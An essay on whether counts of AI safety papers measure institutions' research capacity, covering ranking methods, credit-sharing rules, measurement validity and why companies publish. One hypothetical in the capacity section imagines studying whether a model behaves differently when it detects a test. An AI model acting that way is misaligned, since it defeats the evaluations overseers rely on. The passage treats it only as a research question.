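# Whether publication counts measure institutional capacity for AI safety research

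## What is counted, and what capacity means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Universities, companies, non-profit institutes and some government bodies do it. People often compare these institutions by publication counts, the number of papers each has published in certain venues over certain years. The papers are public, so a count is easy to make and anyone can repeat it. But readers of a count often want to know an institution's capacity, meaning what it could achieve in safety research with the people and resources it has. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so a count can at best serve as a proxy for it.

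### How AI research reaches the public

AI researchers report their work in several forms, and most counts include only some of them. A conference paper is an article that its authors submit to an annual meeting by a fixed deadline. Other researchers review it, and the organisers accept or reject it. The most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the repository arXiv, before peer review or without it. Companies also publish findings as posts on their own websites, some of them as technical as a paper. A system card is a report that a developer issues with a new model, covering the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. It can report months of work by a large team, but rankings rarely count it as a paper. The same project may also appear in several forms, first as a preprint, then as a company post,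 and a year later as a conference paper.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024 in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. About 124,000 were in journals, 62,000 in conference proceedings and 62,000 in preprint repositories. Some of the preprints will later be counted as conference papers, since databases take time to record where a preprint finally appeared. The remaining categories are books, dissertations and "other", so system cards have no category of their own.

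Journals publish twice as many AI papers as conferences do, but the well-known rankings of AI institutions are based mainly on conference papers, because computer scientists favour conferences. In most other sciences, careers depend on journal articles. The Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo for tenure committees, described conference publication as "preferred in the field" and criticised checking whether a candidate's journal articles passed a set number. Departments still favour conferences; Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, recognise them as the typical premier venue for peer-reviewed work.

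Conferences attract researchers partly because they are fast. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS accepted submissions until 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September, so authors could expect an answer in under five months. Journals accept papers on a rolling schedule, with no common date on which a whole field reads the results. Conferences also offer an audience, and NeurIPS (2026) has made room in its December programme for 88 papers that journals had already accepted, to give them more visibility.

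It is less clear how much of the prestige of computer science conferences rests on evidence. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, analysed the citations of over 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and concluded that the discipline values conferences highly. *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science* started from the complaint that computer scientists agreed that conferences had high status but had little quantitative evidence for it. Fournier-Viger, in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, objects that several countries rate journals above conferences, so a count of conference papers alone will understate their universities' output.

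Top conferences are selective, but their decisions are noisy. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Five years earlier the conference had received 9,467. To handle the growth, the program chairs recruited more first-time area chairs (who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision), and they acknowledge that scale makes the process noisier. They also rejected 11 papers for reasons unrelated to the research in them, because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work.

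Such accidents mostly cancel out for an institution with hundreds of submissions, but not for a small safety group. Suppose a group submits eight papers a year, each with a one-in-four chance of acceptance, so that it averages two acceptances a year. Even if the same people keep doing work of the same standard, luck alone will leave the group with no acceptances in about one year out of ten, and with four or more about as often.

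An affiliation is the institution that an author names on the paper, typically an employer or university. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, each ranking needs a rule for dividing the credit. Some affiliations are also missing. OpenAlex reads them from the paper where it can and otherwise infers them from the author's most recent publications, which is risky in a field where people move between universities and companies. Stanford HAI could not establish even a country for 39.3% of the AI publications of 2024. A citation is a reference to a paper in a later one. People use the number of citations as a sign of influence, but citations take years to accumulate.

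Paper counts also leave out some of the work that other researchers use most. The Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) lists open-source software, datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) among the high-impact ways to share research, and asks evaluators to allow for differences between subfields. This omission matters in AI safety, where a group may spend a year developing a test for dangerous abilities that other laboratories then run on every new model, but publish only one paper about it.

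### What falls under AI safety

Anyone who counts safety papers must decide which papers are about safety, and researchers use the term in two senses. The narrow sense covers work to prevent the misuse of advanced AI systems and the loss of control over them. Misuse would include a criminal's use of a model to help with a cyberattack. Loss of control means a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, is a history of a still narrower field, "AI existential safety", which they define as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse.

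The broad sense also includes several older lines of research. Robustness research is about whether a system keeps working when its inputs differ from the data it learned from, or when someone tampers with them. Explainability research is about whether people can find out why a system gave a particular answer, and bias research is about whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, is among those that use the broad sense.

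Choosing a broad or a narrow definition of AI safety can change how institutions rank. A department that has long worked on making image classifiers robust would rank near the top under the broad definition and might not appear under the narrow one. Neither result would be an error, but a reader who worries about loss of control and consults a broad count is reading about a different subject.

### The parts of capacity

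Capacity has several components, and an institution can be strong in one and weak in another. The first is skilled staff who can pose good safety questions and carry out the work, with enough of them to run more than one project. Institutions also need computing power, because many experiments involve training a model or running one thousands of times. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and attributes the growth to large cloud companies and to demand from training and using frontier models. Little of this hardware is going to universities.

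Access to models is separate from computing power. Many studies of behaviour only require sending text to a frontier model through its public interface and reading the replies. Research on what happens inside the model requires its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. For the most capable models, usually only the developer has these. Stanford HAI found that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or the size of the training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outside groups can study open models, whose weights anyone may download, but the findings may not carry over to closed models.

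Money pays for all of this, and how long the funding lasts also matters, because a group with five years of secure funding can attempt things that a group on one-year grants cannot. The last component is freedom to choose problems. A company researcher may have every resource and still be unable to pursue a question, or publish the work, if the answer would reflect badly on the company's product. A professor is usually free to study the same question but may lack the resources to answer it.

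Capacity in this sense differs from four other things that people infer from publication data. Output is the research an institution has completed, whether or not it published the results. Quality is how good that research is. A committee of the Computing Research Association interviewed more than 75 heads of computing units and recommended emphasizing a small number of high-quality contributions; as the Computing Community Consortium reported it, success as a researcher is "not primarily a matter of numbers". Influence is how far other people take up the work. The fourth is the share of its effort that an institution gives to safety. An institution can be very strong in AI and do almost no safety research, so a count of all its AI papers does not show what safety research it does, let alone what it could do if it changed its priorities.

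Two institutions can produce the same number of papers and have very different capacity. Suppose a university institute and a frontier company each complete ten safety papers in a year and publish all ten at NeurIPS. The institute has twelve researchers who work on open models with borrowed computing time, and ten papers is all they can manage. The company has eighty researchers, its own models and its own data centres. A handful of its researchers produced the ten papers, while the rest spent the year building the tools and teams for a much larger programme. Suppose a government then asks both for a study of whether the company's newest model behaves differently when it detects a test. The company could begin that week. The institute could not look inside the model, although any answer it reached might be easier to trust.

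The same gap may appear in real data. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, industry's contribution fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. The latest list may still change because citations take time to accumulate. Even so, the drop is unlikely to mean that companies lost two thirds of their ability to do AI research in two years.

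### From papers to "research capacity"

Some institutions do use publication counts to measure research capacity. The clearest case is the *AI Research Index* (2021) from SPRi, a South Korean policy institute, which set out to measure "the research capacity for AI" of universities around the world. SPRi selected the 500 universities with the most AI publications from 2016 to 2019, which averaged 404 each over the four years. It scored them on the number of publications, citations per publication, and a field-weighted citation measure, which compares a paper's citations with the average for similar papers. The weighted index averaged 46.01 for the 500 universities and 67.26 for the top 100. American universities took four of the top ten places. SPRi concluded that the distribution of AI research capacity among universities resembles a power law, in which a few have a great deal and most have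 little.

All three components of the index come from publication records, so it leaves out staff numbers, computing power and budgets. SPRi also chose the 500 universities by output, which excluded any university with excellent people but few papers, however well those papers did. SPRi defines the index as a value of "research performance" but then presents the result as capacity. This is partly reasonable, because a university that published 400 AI studies evidently had the capacity to produce them. But a low score may mean little capacity, or it may mean that the work went somewhere else. SPRi took a similar step for individuals in its AI Brain Index. It selected leading researchers in 25 countries by their number of AI studies, described a gap in research capacity among them, and rated Korea at 76% of the American level.

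Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, produced an early ranking specifically for AI safety. Yampolskiy (2020), in *2020 World University Ranking*, placed Oxford first, followed by Berkeley, Cambridge, Montreal, Cornell, Chalmers, Stanford, ETH Zurich, Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon. He wrote that the list rested "solely on his biased opinion", and he left out his own university to reduce the bias. He had also considered, to a certain degree, reputation, search results, the quantity, quality and impact of papers, and the number of scholars who worked on safety full time. The number of full-time scholars is a component of capacity itself, and SPRi's index includes nothing like it. Yampolskiy gave no weights, so nobody can recompute the ranking or tell how much the papers mattered. He also excluded all industry laboratories by definition, so the list doesn't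 cover everywhere safety research could happen. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, both had safety teams by then.

News reports draw the inference more loosely. *AI研究格局巨變* ("A great change in the AI research landscape"), an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reported an analysis of the 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, broken down by institution. Mainland China had 43.7% of the papers and the United States had 31.9%. Tsinghua University had 332 papers and Stanford had 177. The article presented these figures as a sign that the centre of AI research was moving to East Asia. It also praised Chinese researchers for concentrating on technical results while their colleagues in Silicon Valley got caught up in debates about AI safety. If that description is fair, a country could lead in AI papers while devoting a smaller share of its effort to safety.

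Publications are easier to defend as evidence that a research effort exists than as a measure of its size. A question on the prediction market Manifold asked whether, before 2025, at least 25 of the world's top 100 universities would have professors running technical work on the safety of human-level or superhuman AI. Three papers or blog posts in a year on the catastrophic risks of such AI counted as proof that a university had an effort of this kind, as did the announcement of a new centre. Even under these criteria, the question resolved to "no".

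How much harm a wrong reading does depends on who relies on it and for what. Students use rankings to decide where to apply. Berger's *CSRankings* ranks computer science institutions by faculty publications at selective conferences. According to its *FAQ*, the primary audience is prospective graduate students, and the database lists only academics who can supervise a doctorate in computer science on their own. That restriction makes sense for students, who need a supervisor. But a student works with one research group, and a university's total can be high even if nobody there supervises work on safety.

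Funders face a harder problem because their grants change the capacity they are trying to judge. A grant helps most when a group has good staff but lacks money, and such a group may well have few publications because it could not afford the experiments. Funders who rely on publication counts will tend to pass over such a group in favour of groups that already had what they needed. Governments choosing whom to consult want people who understand the most capable systems and will speak frankly about them. But the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it, which has a stake in their advice.

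## Measurement theory: when a count can stand in for capacity

Research has to get through several stages before it adds to an institution's publication count, and some of it drops out on the way. A simple equation helps to keep track of the losses:

N = C × s × r × q × d

C is the institution's research staff, measured in researcher-years (one person working for one year). The staff spend a share s of that time on safety and finish r safety studies per researcher-year spent on it. A share q of those studies appears in the venues the ranking covers, and the database credits a share d of those papers to the right institution. The resulting count is N = C × s × r × q × d. The product q × d is the count's coverage, the share of the institution's safety research that the ranking contains and credits correctly.

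The equation is an illustrative model that is not based on data, and C represents only one part of capacity. The equation has no separate variables for computing power, model access, money or freedom, though some of these affect r. For example, a team that waits weeks for computing time will finish fewer studies.

An invented example shows how the factors can work against each other:

| | University group | Company |
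|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years (C) | 40 | 200 |
| Share of time spent on safety (s) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Studies finished per researcher-year (r) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Share that reaches counted venues (q) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share that the database credits correctly (d) | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Safety studies finished | 15 | 50 |
| Papers in the count (N) | 8.55 | 3.5 |

The company has five times as many researchers as the university and finishes more than three times as many studies, but it gets fewer than half as many papers. Most of the reversal comes from q. If the company placed 60% of its studies in counted venues, as the university does, it would have 21 papers, and about 24% would be enough to match the university's count. The company's lower r may not mean that its researchers work more slowly, since a company with its own data centres can take on larger studies that use more staff time.

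Whether a factor is a distortion depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is who works on safety now, s is part of the answer. But s is a distortion for a government that wants to know who could work on safety in an emergency, because an institution can usually change its priorities faster than it can hire and train people.

### How closely a count follows staff numbers

The example proves only that a reversal can happen. How far to trust a whole ranking depends on how much the other four factors vary between institutions. Multiplied together they give k, the number of counted papers per researcher-year, so that N = C × k. In the example k is about 0.21 for the university and 0.018 for the company, a twelvefold difference. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

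log N = log C + log k

Write σC for the standard deviation of log C across institutions (a measure of how widely they differ in staff) and σk for the standard deviation of log k. If C and k are independent, the correlation between log N and log C is

σC / √(σC² + σk²)

A correlation of 1 would mean that the count followed staff numbers perfectly, and 0 that it did not follow them at all. The formula gives 0.89 when σk is half of σC and 0.71 when the two are equal. If both logarithms follow a bell curve, the institution with more researchers also has more papers in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs in the first case and 75% in the second.

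Independence is a generous assumption, though. The best-equipped institutions might publish the smallest share of their work, and then C and k would be negatively correlated. With ρ for the correlation between log C and log k, the general formula is

(σC + ρσk) / √(σC² + σk² + 2ρσCσk)

With equal spreads and ρ = −0.8, the correlation between papers and staff drops to about 0.32. The count then ranks the better-staffed institution first in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If σk is 1.5 times σC, the same ρ makes the correlation slightly negative, at about −0.22, so reversing the ranking would make it slightly more accurate. These values of ρ are hypothetical, and ρ could also be positive. If well-staffed institutions published more freely than small ones, so that ρ was +0.5, equal spreads would give a correlation of 0.87.

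More years of data reduce some of this variation but not all of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with measurements of height. Repeated readings from a ruler have small random errors, so their average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more than women do, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Similarly, luck with reviewers evens out over several conferences, but a company policy against publishing lowers the count every year.

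### Testing a measure when nobody knows the true score

Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. Nobody can observe either directly, so a psychologist who writes a test has no true scores to compare its results with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an unobservable attribute a construct and set out how to validate tests of one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures.

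Cronbach and Meehl test a claim about what a test measures by working out what else should be true if the claim is right, and then checking. In one of their hypothetical examples, a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is. These correlations fit the claim, but the test might instead be measuring academic ambition. If so, it should also correlate with social class and career aims. It hardly does, which makes that explanation less likely.

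One easy check on publication counts is whether institutions with a dedicated safety team publish more safety papers than institutions without one. Failing this check would be strong evidence against using the count as a measure of capacity, but passing it would reveal little about how the top institutions rank. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse match between test scores and group membership. In their example, churchgoers should score higher than other people on a questionnaire about attitudes to the Church, even though going to church is not itself an attitude.

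They also asked investigators to estimate how valid a test is, rather than declare it valid, and showed how to set rough limits on that estimate. Suppose a paper count correlates at 0.40 with how freely institutions let their staff publish, and suppose that this freedom is unrelated to capacity. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the variation in the count is unrelated to capacity. If the count also correlates at 0.60 with a partial measure of capacity, such as the number of safety staff, the same arithmetic gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the share that reflects capacity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the count valid or invalid.

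Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing, where they argue that people often confuse a construct with the number that stands in for it. Their scheme has been used elsewhere in AI. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on it to examine language models that act as judges.

One test of a measure is content validity, or how fully it covers the concept. A publication count covers capacity poorly. It reflects staff and, more loosely, the equipment that helps them finish studies. It barely reflects unused capacity, so a laboratory that could start a large safety programme tomorrow but has not done so may score zero.

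A good measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing, a property called convergent validity. For capacity, the obvious candidates are safety staff, budgets and expert judgement, which a later section compares with publication counts. The comparison only helps if the other measure has different faults. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Several of these scores treat arrests as if they were crimes, so they will tend to agree with each other whether or not they are right. Agreement between CSRankings and SPRi's index would likewise be weak evidence that either measures capacity, since both draw on publication records.

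Disagreement between measures is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that two sound measures can correlate weakly if some other attribute raises one and lowers the other. Commercial pressure could do this to payroll and publication counts, because a company with a valuable product can afford more researchers but has more to lose by publishing what they find. A weak correlation between the two would not show which was the worse guide to capacity.

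A further test, discriminant validity, is whether the count tracks something other than capacity more closely than it should. Likely candidates are the size of a computer science department and an institution's attitude to publishing. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar case from American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need of extra care, but used a model that predicted patients' future costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had received less care for comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy. A funder who relies on publication counts could misjudge institutions in the same way, because papers depend on the opportunity to publish as well as on capacity, just as costs depend on access to care as well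 as on need.

### Output without inputs

Abramo and D'Angelo (2014), in *How do you define and measure research productivity?*, object to counts on economic grounds. They treat research as a production process that uses people, instruments and accumulated knowledge to produce new knowledge, partly as publications and partly as unwritten know-how. The efficiency of such a process is its productivity, or output per unit of input. *Comparison of research productivity of Italian and Norwegian professors and universities* (2019) defines productivity as the value of output per euro spent on research. On this view, a publication count alone is a weak measure of how well an institution performs, because it leaves out what the papers cost.

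Abramo and D'Angelo argue that counting papers per researcher would make sense only if every paper had the same value. Their own indicator, Fractional Scientific Strength, weights each publication by its citations relative to its field, divides the credit among co-authors, and adjusts for differences in pay, or in academic rank where salaries are unknown. In *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators* (2018), they also argue that indicators such as average citations per paper do not measure research performance. A group's average falls when it publishes an extra paper with fewer citations than that average, even though the group has produced more.

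Productivity is the ratio of output to inputs, while capacity is closer to the inputs themselves. Without data on inputs, it is hard to infer either from a publication count. Abramo (2018), in *Bibliometric evaluation of research performance*, writes the production process as Q = F(K, L), where Q is output, L is labour and K is all other inputs. Someone who knows only Q cannot work out K and L. Abramo also holds that publication data cannot support evaluation in fields where databases cover little of the output, mainly the arts and humanities. By that standard, nobody should use a count to evaluate the invented company, whose coverage is 7%, compared with 57% for the university group.

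Other specialists in research measurement accept part of this. *The elephant in the room* (2016), a reply to Abramo and D'Angelo, calls some of their statements too extreme, especially their rejection of every concept of performance except their own. But it agrees that the usual indicators ignore productivity and recommends exploring ways to use input data more often.

The best defence of counts accepts the economics but holds that within one sector, where institutions share the same habits, k may vary so little that counts still reflect inputs. University computer scientists nearly all want to publish, they send their papers to the same conferences, and their careers depend on the results. In the model, if k never differs by more than a factor of two between the institutions in a ranking, then any institution with more than twice as many papers as another must also have more researchers.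 Smaller leads may be due to k alone. Between the university and the company in the example, k differs by a factor of twelve, so only a lead of more than twelve to one would show that the one with more papers also has more researchers.

This defence needs the assumptions that Abramo and D'Angelo make when they lack better data, namely that units in the same field have the same resources and that individuals spend about the same number of hours on research. They consider most of their assumptions legitimate for Italian universities, where the state system assigns every professor to exactly one of 370 research fields. AI safety has no such classification, and s could differ widely between two computer science departments of the same size. Abramo and D'Angelo also note that universities can differ even within a field, for example in teaching loads, the number of doctoral students, and how inclined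 researchers are to put their results into forms other than papers. Large leads between similar universities are therefore probably informative about staff, especially if the ranking covers several years and counts only safety papers, but small leads and most comparisons between universities and companies are not.

### Why companies publish at all

Companies have a less obvious reason to publish than professors, whose jobs require it, because a paper gives rivals for free what the company paid to find out. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, argued that companies publish because they need links with other research organisations. Much of what a laboratory knows is tacit, meaning that its staff have it as skill and experience but have not written it down. Outsiders cannot inspect this knowledge, but a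 good paper suggests that it exists. Such a paper also helps the company build the technical reputation it needs before university scientists will trade information with it.

In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and found five groups of incentives. The studies most often discussed access to outside knowledge and resources (35.4%), followed by attracting and keeping researchers (33.5%). The other incentives were reputation, intellectual property strategy, and help in selling products. On recruitment, they cite a study by Stern of biologists seeking jobs after postdoctoral work, in which the more science-oriented employers offered lower wages. Other research they review found that companies probably have to pay researchers more if they forbid them to publish, and that this premium is higher for people who trained at highly ranked institutions.

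Publishing also leaks knowledge to competitors, which Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, regard as the main drawback of disclosure. A company that weighs this leakage against the benefits will choose q for business reasons, and its choice may have little to do with how much research it does. An unknown start-up that needs investors and staff may publish nearly everything it can. A famous company can attract both with a few impressive papers, and each further paper adds less to its reputation but still risks helping competitors. If companies generally behave like this, C and k will be negatively correlated. Safety research might be a partial exception, because some of it gives rivals little commercial help and may reassure customers and regulators.

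Companies sometimes publish more because they are behind. Rotolo and colleagues describe "defensive publishing", in which a company that is losing a patent race publishes some of its results so that the leader has to go further before it can claim an invention. This is probably rare in AI safety.

Arora and colleagues studied 4,608 companies listed in the United States over the years 1980 to 2006, all of which spent money on research and development and held at least one patent. Only 2,535 of them, or 55%, published at least one scientific article in that time. The publishing companies were larger and spent more on research and development, so whether a company publishes at all gives some indication of its resources. But a publication count gives the other 45% the same score of zero, whatever research they did.

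A company's paper count can change very differently from its other output, as it did at IBM. According to Arora and colleagues, IBM published 594 scientific articles in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. Someone who counted only papers would conclude that IBM's output was about the same in 2006 as in 1981. In 1989 the company changed its reward system to require scientists to earn between 25% and 50% of their points through patents, and it also moved its research towards commercial goals.

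When a company publishes fewer papers, it may be doing less research or keeping more of it secret. Arora and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by looking at what buyers paid to acquire other companies. If businesses had merely become more secretive, they reasoned, buyers should still have paid a premium for companies with strong science. In the earlier half of the acquisitions, companies with more papers did sell for more, other things being equal, but in the later half this premium disappeared. They concluded that secrecy was unlikely to be the main explanation and that large companies were withdrawing from research.

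One weakness of this test is that it uses papers to measure the scientific strength of the companies for sale. If those companies had also become more secretive, their papers would have been a poorer guide to their strength, and the link with price would have weakened even if buyers valued science as much as ever. Official American statistics provide better support because they don't depend on papers. They show that the share of corporate research and development spending that went to research rather than development fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009, although someone still has to judge where research ends and development begins. For a frontier company that began publishing fewer safety papers, the equivalent evidence would be its spending on safety research or the number of people doing it.

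## Rankings built on top conference papers

Rankings based on top conference papers cover AI research in general. How far their results apply to safety research depends partly on the ranking method.

### Building a ranking

The compiler first chooses the conferences and years, then collects the accepted papers, extracts the authors' affiliations, and merges different names for the same institution. The compiler then uses some rule to divide the credit for each paper and adds up each institution's total. Each of these steps can change the order of the ranking, although most of them look clerical.

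The choice of venues can change a ranking completely. Gleb Chuvpilo, a partner at the investment firm Thundermark Capital, analysed the 2,200 papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML in 2019. According to ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019), Google came first and the highest Chinese institution, Tsinghua University, came 15th. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted AI articles from 2017 to 2022, including those published outside top conferences. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the five institutions with the most articles are all Chinese, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads with nearly 20,000.

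Arnout Devos compiles tables of papers by members of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. In *ICLR 2026*, which covers one conference, he warns that some papers may be missing because conferences do not consistently provide lists. The lists also do not consistently include ORCID identifiers (unique numbers for researchers), so he has to match authors by name, which occasionally produces a wrong match.

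Affiliations cause more trouble, because many researchers have more than one. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracks where leading AI researchers work. Under its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, an author who lists both a university and a company counts for whichever one appears in the email address on the paper. This is quick and consistent, but a professor who spends most of the week at a company may still use her university address. For NeurIPS 2025, AI World, a European data project, used the affiliations that authors had registered on OpenReview, a website that handles conference submissions. For ICLR 2026 it switched to the affiliations printed in the papers, which its *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) describes as more robust. A registered profile may include a job that had nothing to do with the paper.

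Deciding which names to merge also takes judgement. Google and DeepMind may appear as one institution or as two. *Who is leading the AI talent and technology race?* (Zavrel, 2021) combined them in a count of NeurIPS 2021 papers, and together they had more papers than any country except the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The combined total can't be used to compare DeepMind with OpenAI.

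### One paper under different rules

Suppose a paper has four authors. The first author is a student at university A, the second is her professor, and the other two are researchers at company B. The credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | University A | Company B | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lead attribution (first author) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
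| CSRankings | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One credit per author | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Whole counting favours institutions that collaborate a lot. If university A writes ten papers with ten different partners, it gets ten credits, the same as a university that wrote ten papers alone. Fractional counting removes this advantage by dividing the credit for each paper. MacroPolo divides it equally among the authors, while other compilers divide it among the institutions. The two methods give the same result when each institution has the same number of authors on the paper. If university A has two authors and a company has three, university A gets 0.4 under MacroPolo's method and 0.5 under the other. MacroPolo assumes that an equal split among authors fairly represents each institution's contribution, though one author may have done most of the work.

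Lead attribution is meant to address that problem by assuming that the first author listed did the most work. But theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so in their field the rule favors universities whose staff have surnames near the start of the alphabet.

No version records who supplied the equipment. Suppose the company in the example gave the student access to the internals of its newest model, and she ran all the experiments. Lead attribution would credit university A with the entire paper, although A could not repeat the study without the company. This is a serious omission when measuring capacity, and changing the fractions doesn't fix it.

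### CSRankings

CSRankings gives each author an equal share of a paper but counts only the shares of academics in its database. To be listed, an academic must hold a tenure-track post of at least 75% of full time and be able to supervise doctoral students alone. If a listed professor, a student and two company researchers write a paper, only the professor's quarter counts. The student's quarter can count later if she becomes a listed professor. The company's half never counts, because the database contains no companies.

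The compilers could have divided the credit among listed academics only, which would have given university A the whole paper. According to the CSRankings FAQ, this would favour collaboration with industry over collaboration with other academics, and every score would change whenever someone entered or left the database. The reasoning is sound for a ranking of universities, but dividing credit among all authors is awkward for safety research, because working with the developer is one of the few ways a professor can study the inside of a closed model. If two of the developer's researchers join a paper that she would otherwise have written with one student, her university's credit falls from a half to a quarter.

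The site covers 27 areas of computer science, and users choose which to include. For each area it adds up a university's shares to get an adjusted count, c. It then combines the n chosen areas with a geometric mean:

average count = [(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

Multiplying the areas together keeps a field that publishes thousands of papers from outweighing one that publishes a few hundred. It also rewards breadth. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, gives the example of a university with 10 papers in each of two areas and another with 50 papers in one area and none in the other. The first scores higher despite having 30 fewer papers, with √(11 × 11) = 11 against √(51 × 1) ≈ 7.1.

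This affects real universities that concentrate on AI. For 2019 to 2023, Zhejiang University was 17th on CSRankings, but ninth when Luo weighted each paper by the average effort in its area and added up the results. KAIST in South Korea rose from 18th to 13th. Luo attributes such differences largely to the geometric mean. A user can avoid the problem by selecting machine learning alone, because the formula then reduces to the adjusted count plus one. But users can't select AI safety, because it is not one of the 27 areas. To qualify, a field needs at least 50 American research universities with papers in its top conferences over the past ten years, and safety researchers mostly publish at the conferences of other fields.

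CSRankings deliberately leaves out citations. Its FAQ cites universities that instruct their staff to cite each other, and "citation cartels" of researchers who privately agree to do the same. Citation data are not freely available for all papers, and Google Scholar often confuses authors with similar names. The FAQ also argues that publication at a selective conference is already a proxy for citations, since papers there are cited more on average. MacroPolo also leaves out citations, adding that survey articles attract them easily whether or not they are original. Without citations, a paper nobody used counts as much as one that changed the field.

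Matthew Green, a cryptographer, criticised CSRankings in 2017 on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He worried mainly about the behaviour it would encourage. When a professor lets a second student join a paper, her share of the credit falls from a half to a third, even if the student improves the paper dramatically. Theory papers tend to have fewer authors than papers about building systems, so splitting credit this way favours theorists in a field such as computer security. Work that appears outside the listed conferences receives no credit. Green also thought the list was arbitrary because it allowed only three conferences per field, which left out NDSS, a security conference. CSRankings now lists NDSS too, in a separate group below the other three.

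Several readers defended the site in the comments under Green's post. The data and code are public, so anyone can check a score or propose a correction. When one reader complained that almost half of his laboratory's faculty were missing, another told him to submit their names. The rule is clear enough to apply by hand. Inflating a score with weak papers is hard because the conferences reject more than 70% of submissions. Green himself thought the site a decent effort. The main alternative, the ranking by *US News and World Report*, is based entirely on surveys of department heads and directors of graduate studies.

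One of these readers also wrote that the count will be representative if departments publish in the listed conferences with roughly the same probability. In the model from the previous section, this means that q, the share of studies that reach counted venues, barely varies. That is plausible for machine learning groups at universities, but it fails for computational biology, where another reader found that some of the best departments were missing because they publish in journals. A safety group that releases its work mainly as software, tests or web reports is undercounted in the same way. Open data lets people correct missing names and wrong affiliations, but it doesn't let them add studies that never went to a listed conference.

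Another reader objected that adding up papers rewards large departments of mediocre quality. This is less of a problem for measuring capacity, because a large department has more people. When Plaintext Group divided paper counts by faculty numbers, Rutgers did well and Harvard did badly. That ratio is useful for judging a department's efficiency, but a government looking for people to start a large project would care more about the total.

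### Results for universities and companies

Chuvpilo's 2019 table ranks universities and companies together. Google scored 167.3, about twice Stanford's 82.3, and MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley came next. Microsoft was sixth with 51.9. ActuIA's report does not explain how he assigned credit, but the scores in his table of regions add up to about 2,182, close to the 2,200 papers he analysed. He therefore seems to have used some form of fractional counting, with one credit per paper.

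MacroPolo ranked institutions for the same year using only NeurIPS papers. China Banking News reported the top five as Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Microsoft Research, in that order. The order at the top is nearly the same as Chuvpilo's. But MacroPolo had Tsinghua and Facebook tied for ninth, while Chuvpilo had Facebook eighth and Tsinghua 15th, even though the two rankings applied similar rules to overlapping sets of papers.

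OpenAI is missing from Chuvpilo's list of the 20 leading companies, where the lowest score is 3.5. Unless he overlooked it, OpenAI scored no higher than that in the year it released GPT-2, an early large language model, while Criteo, a French advertising company, scored 3.9. Two years later Zavrel proposed the number of NeurIPS papers as a proxy for the quality of innovation in AI, but noted that OpenAI, Apple and Tesla were missing from his chart of companies. He attributed Apple's and Tesla's absence to secrecy and said he could only speculate about OpenAI's. A proxy that leaves out OpenAI can't be a good guide to which companies could build or study the most advanced language models.

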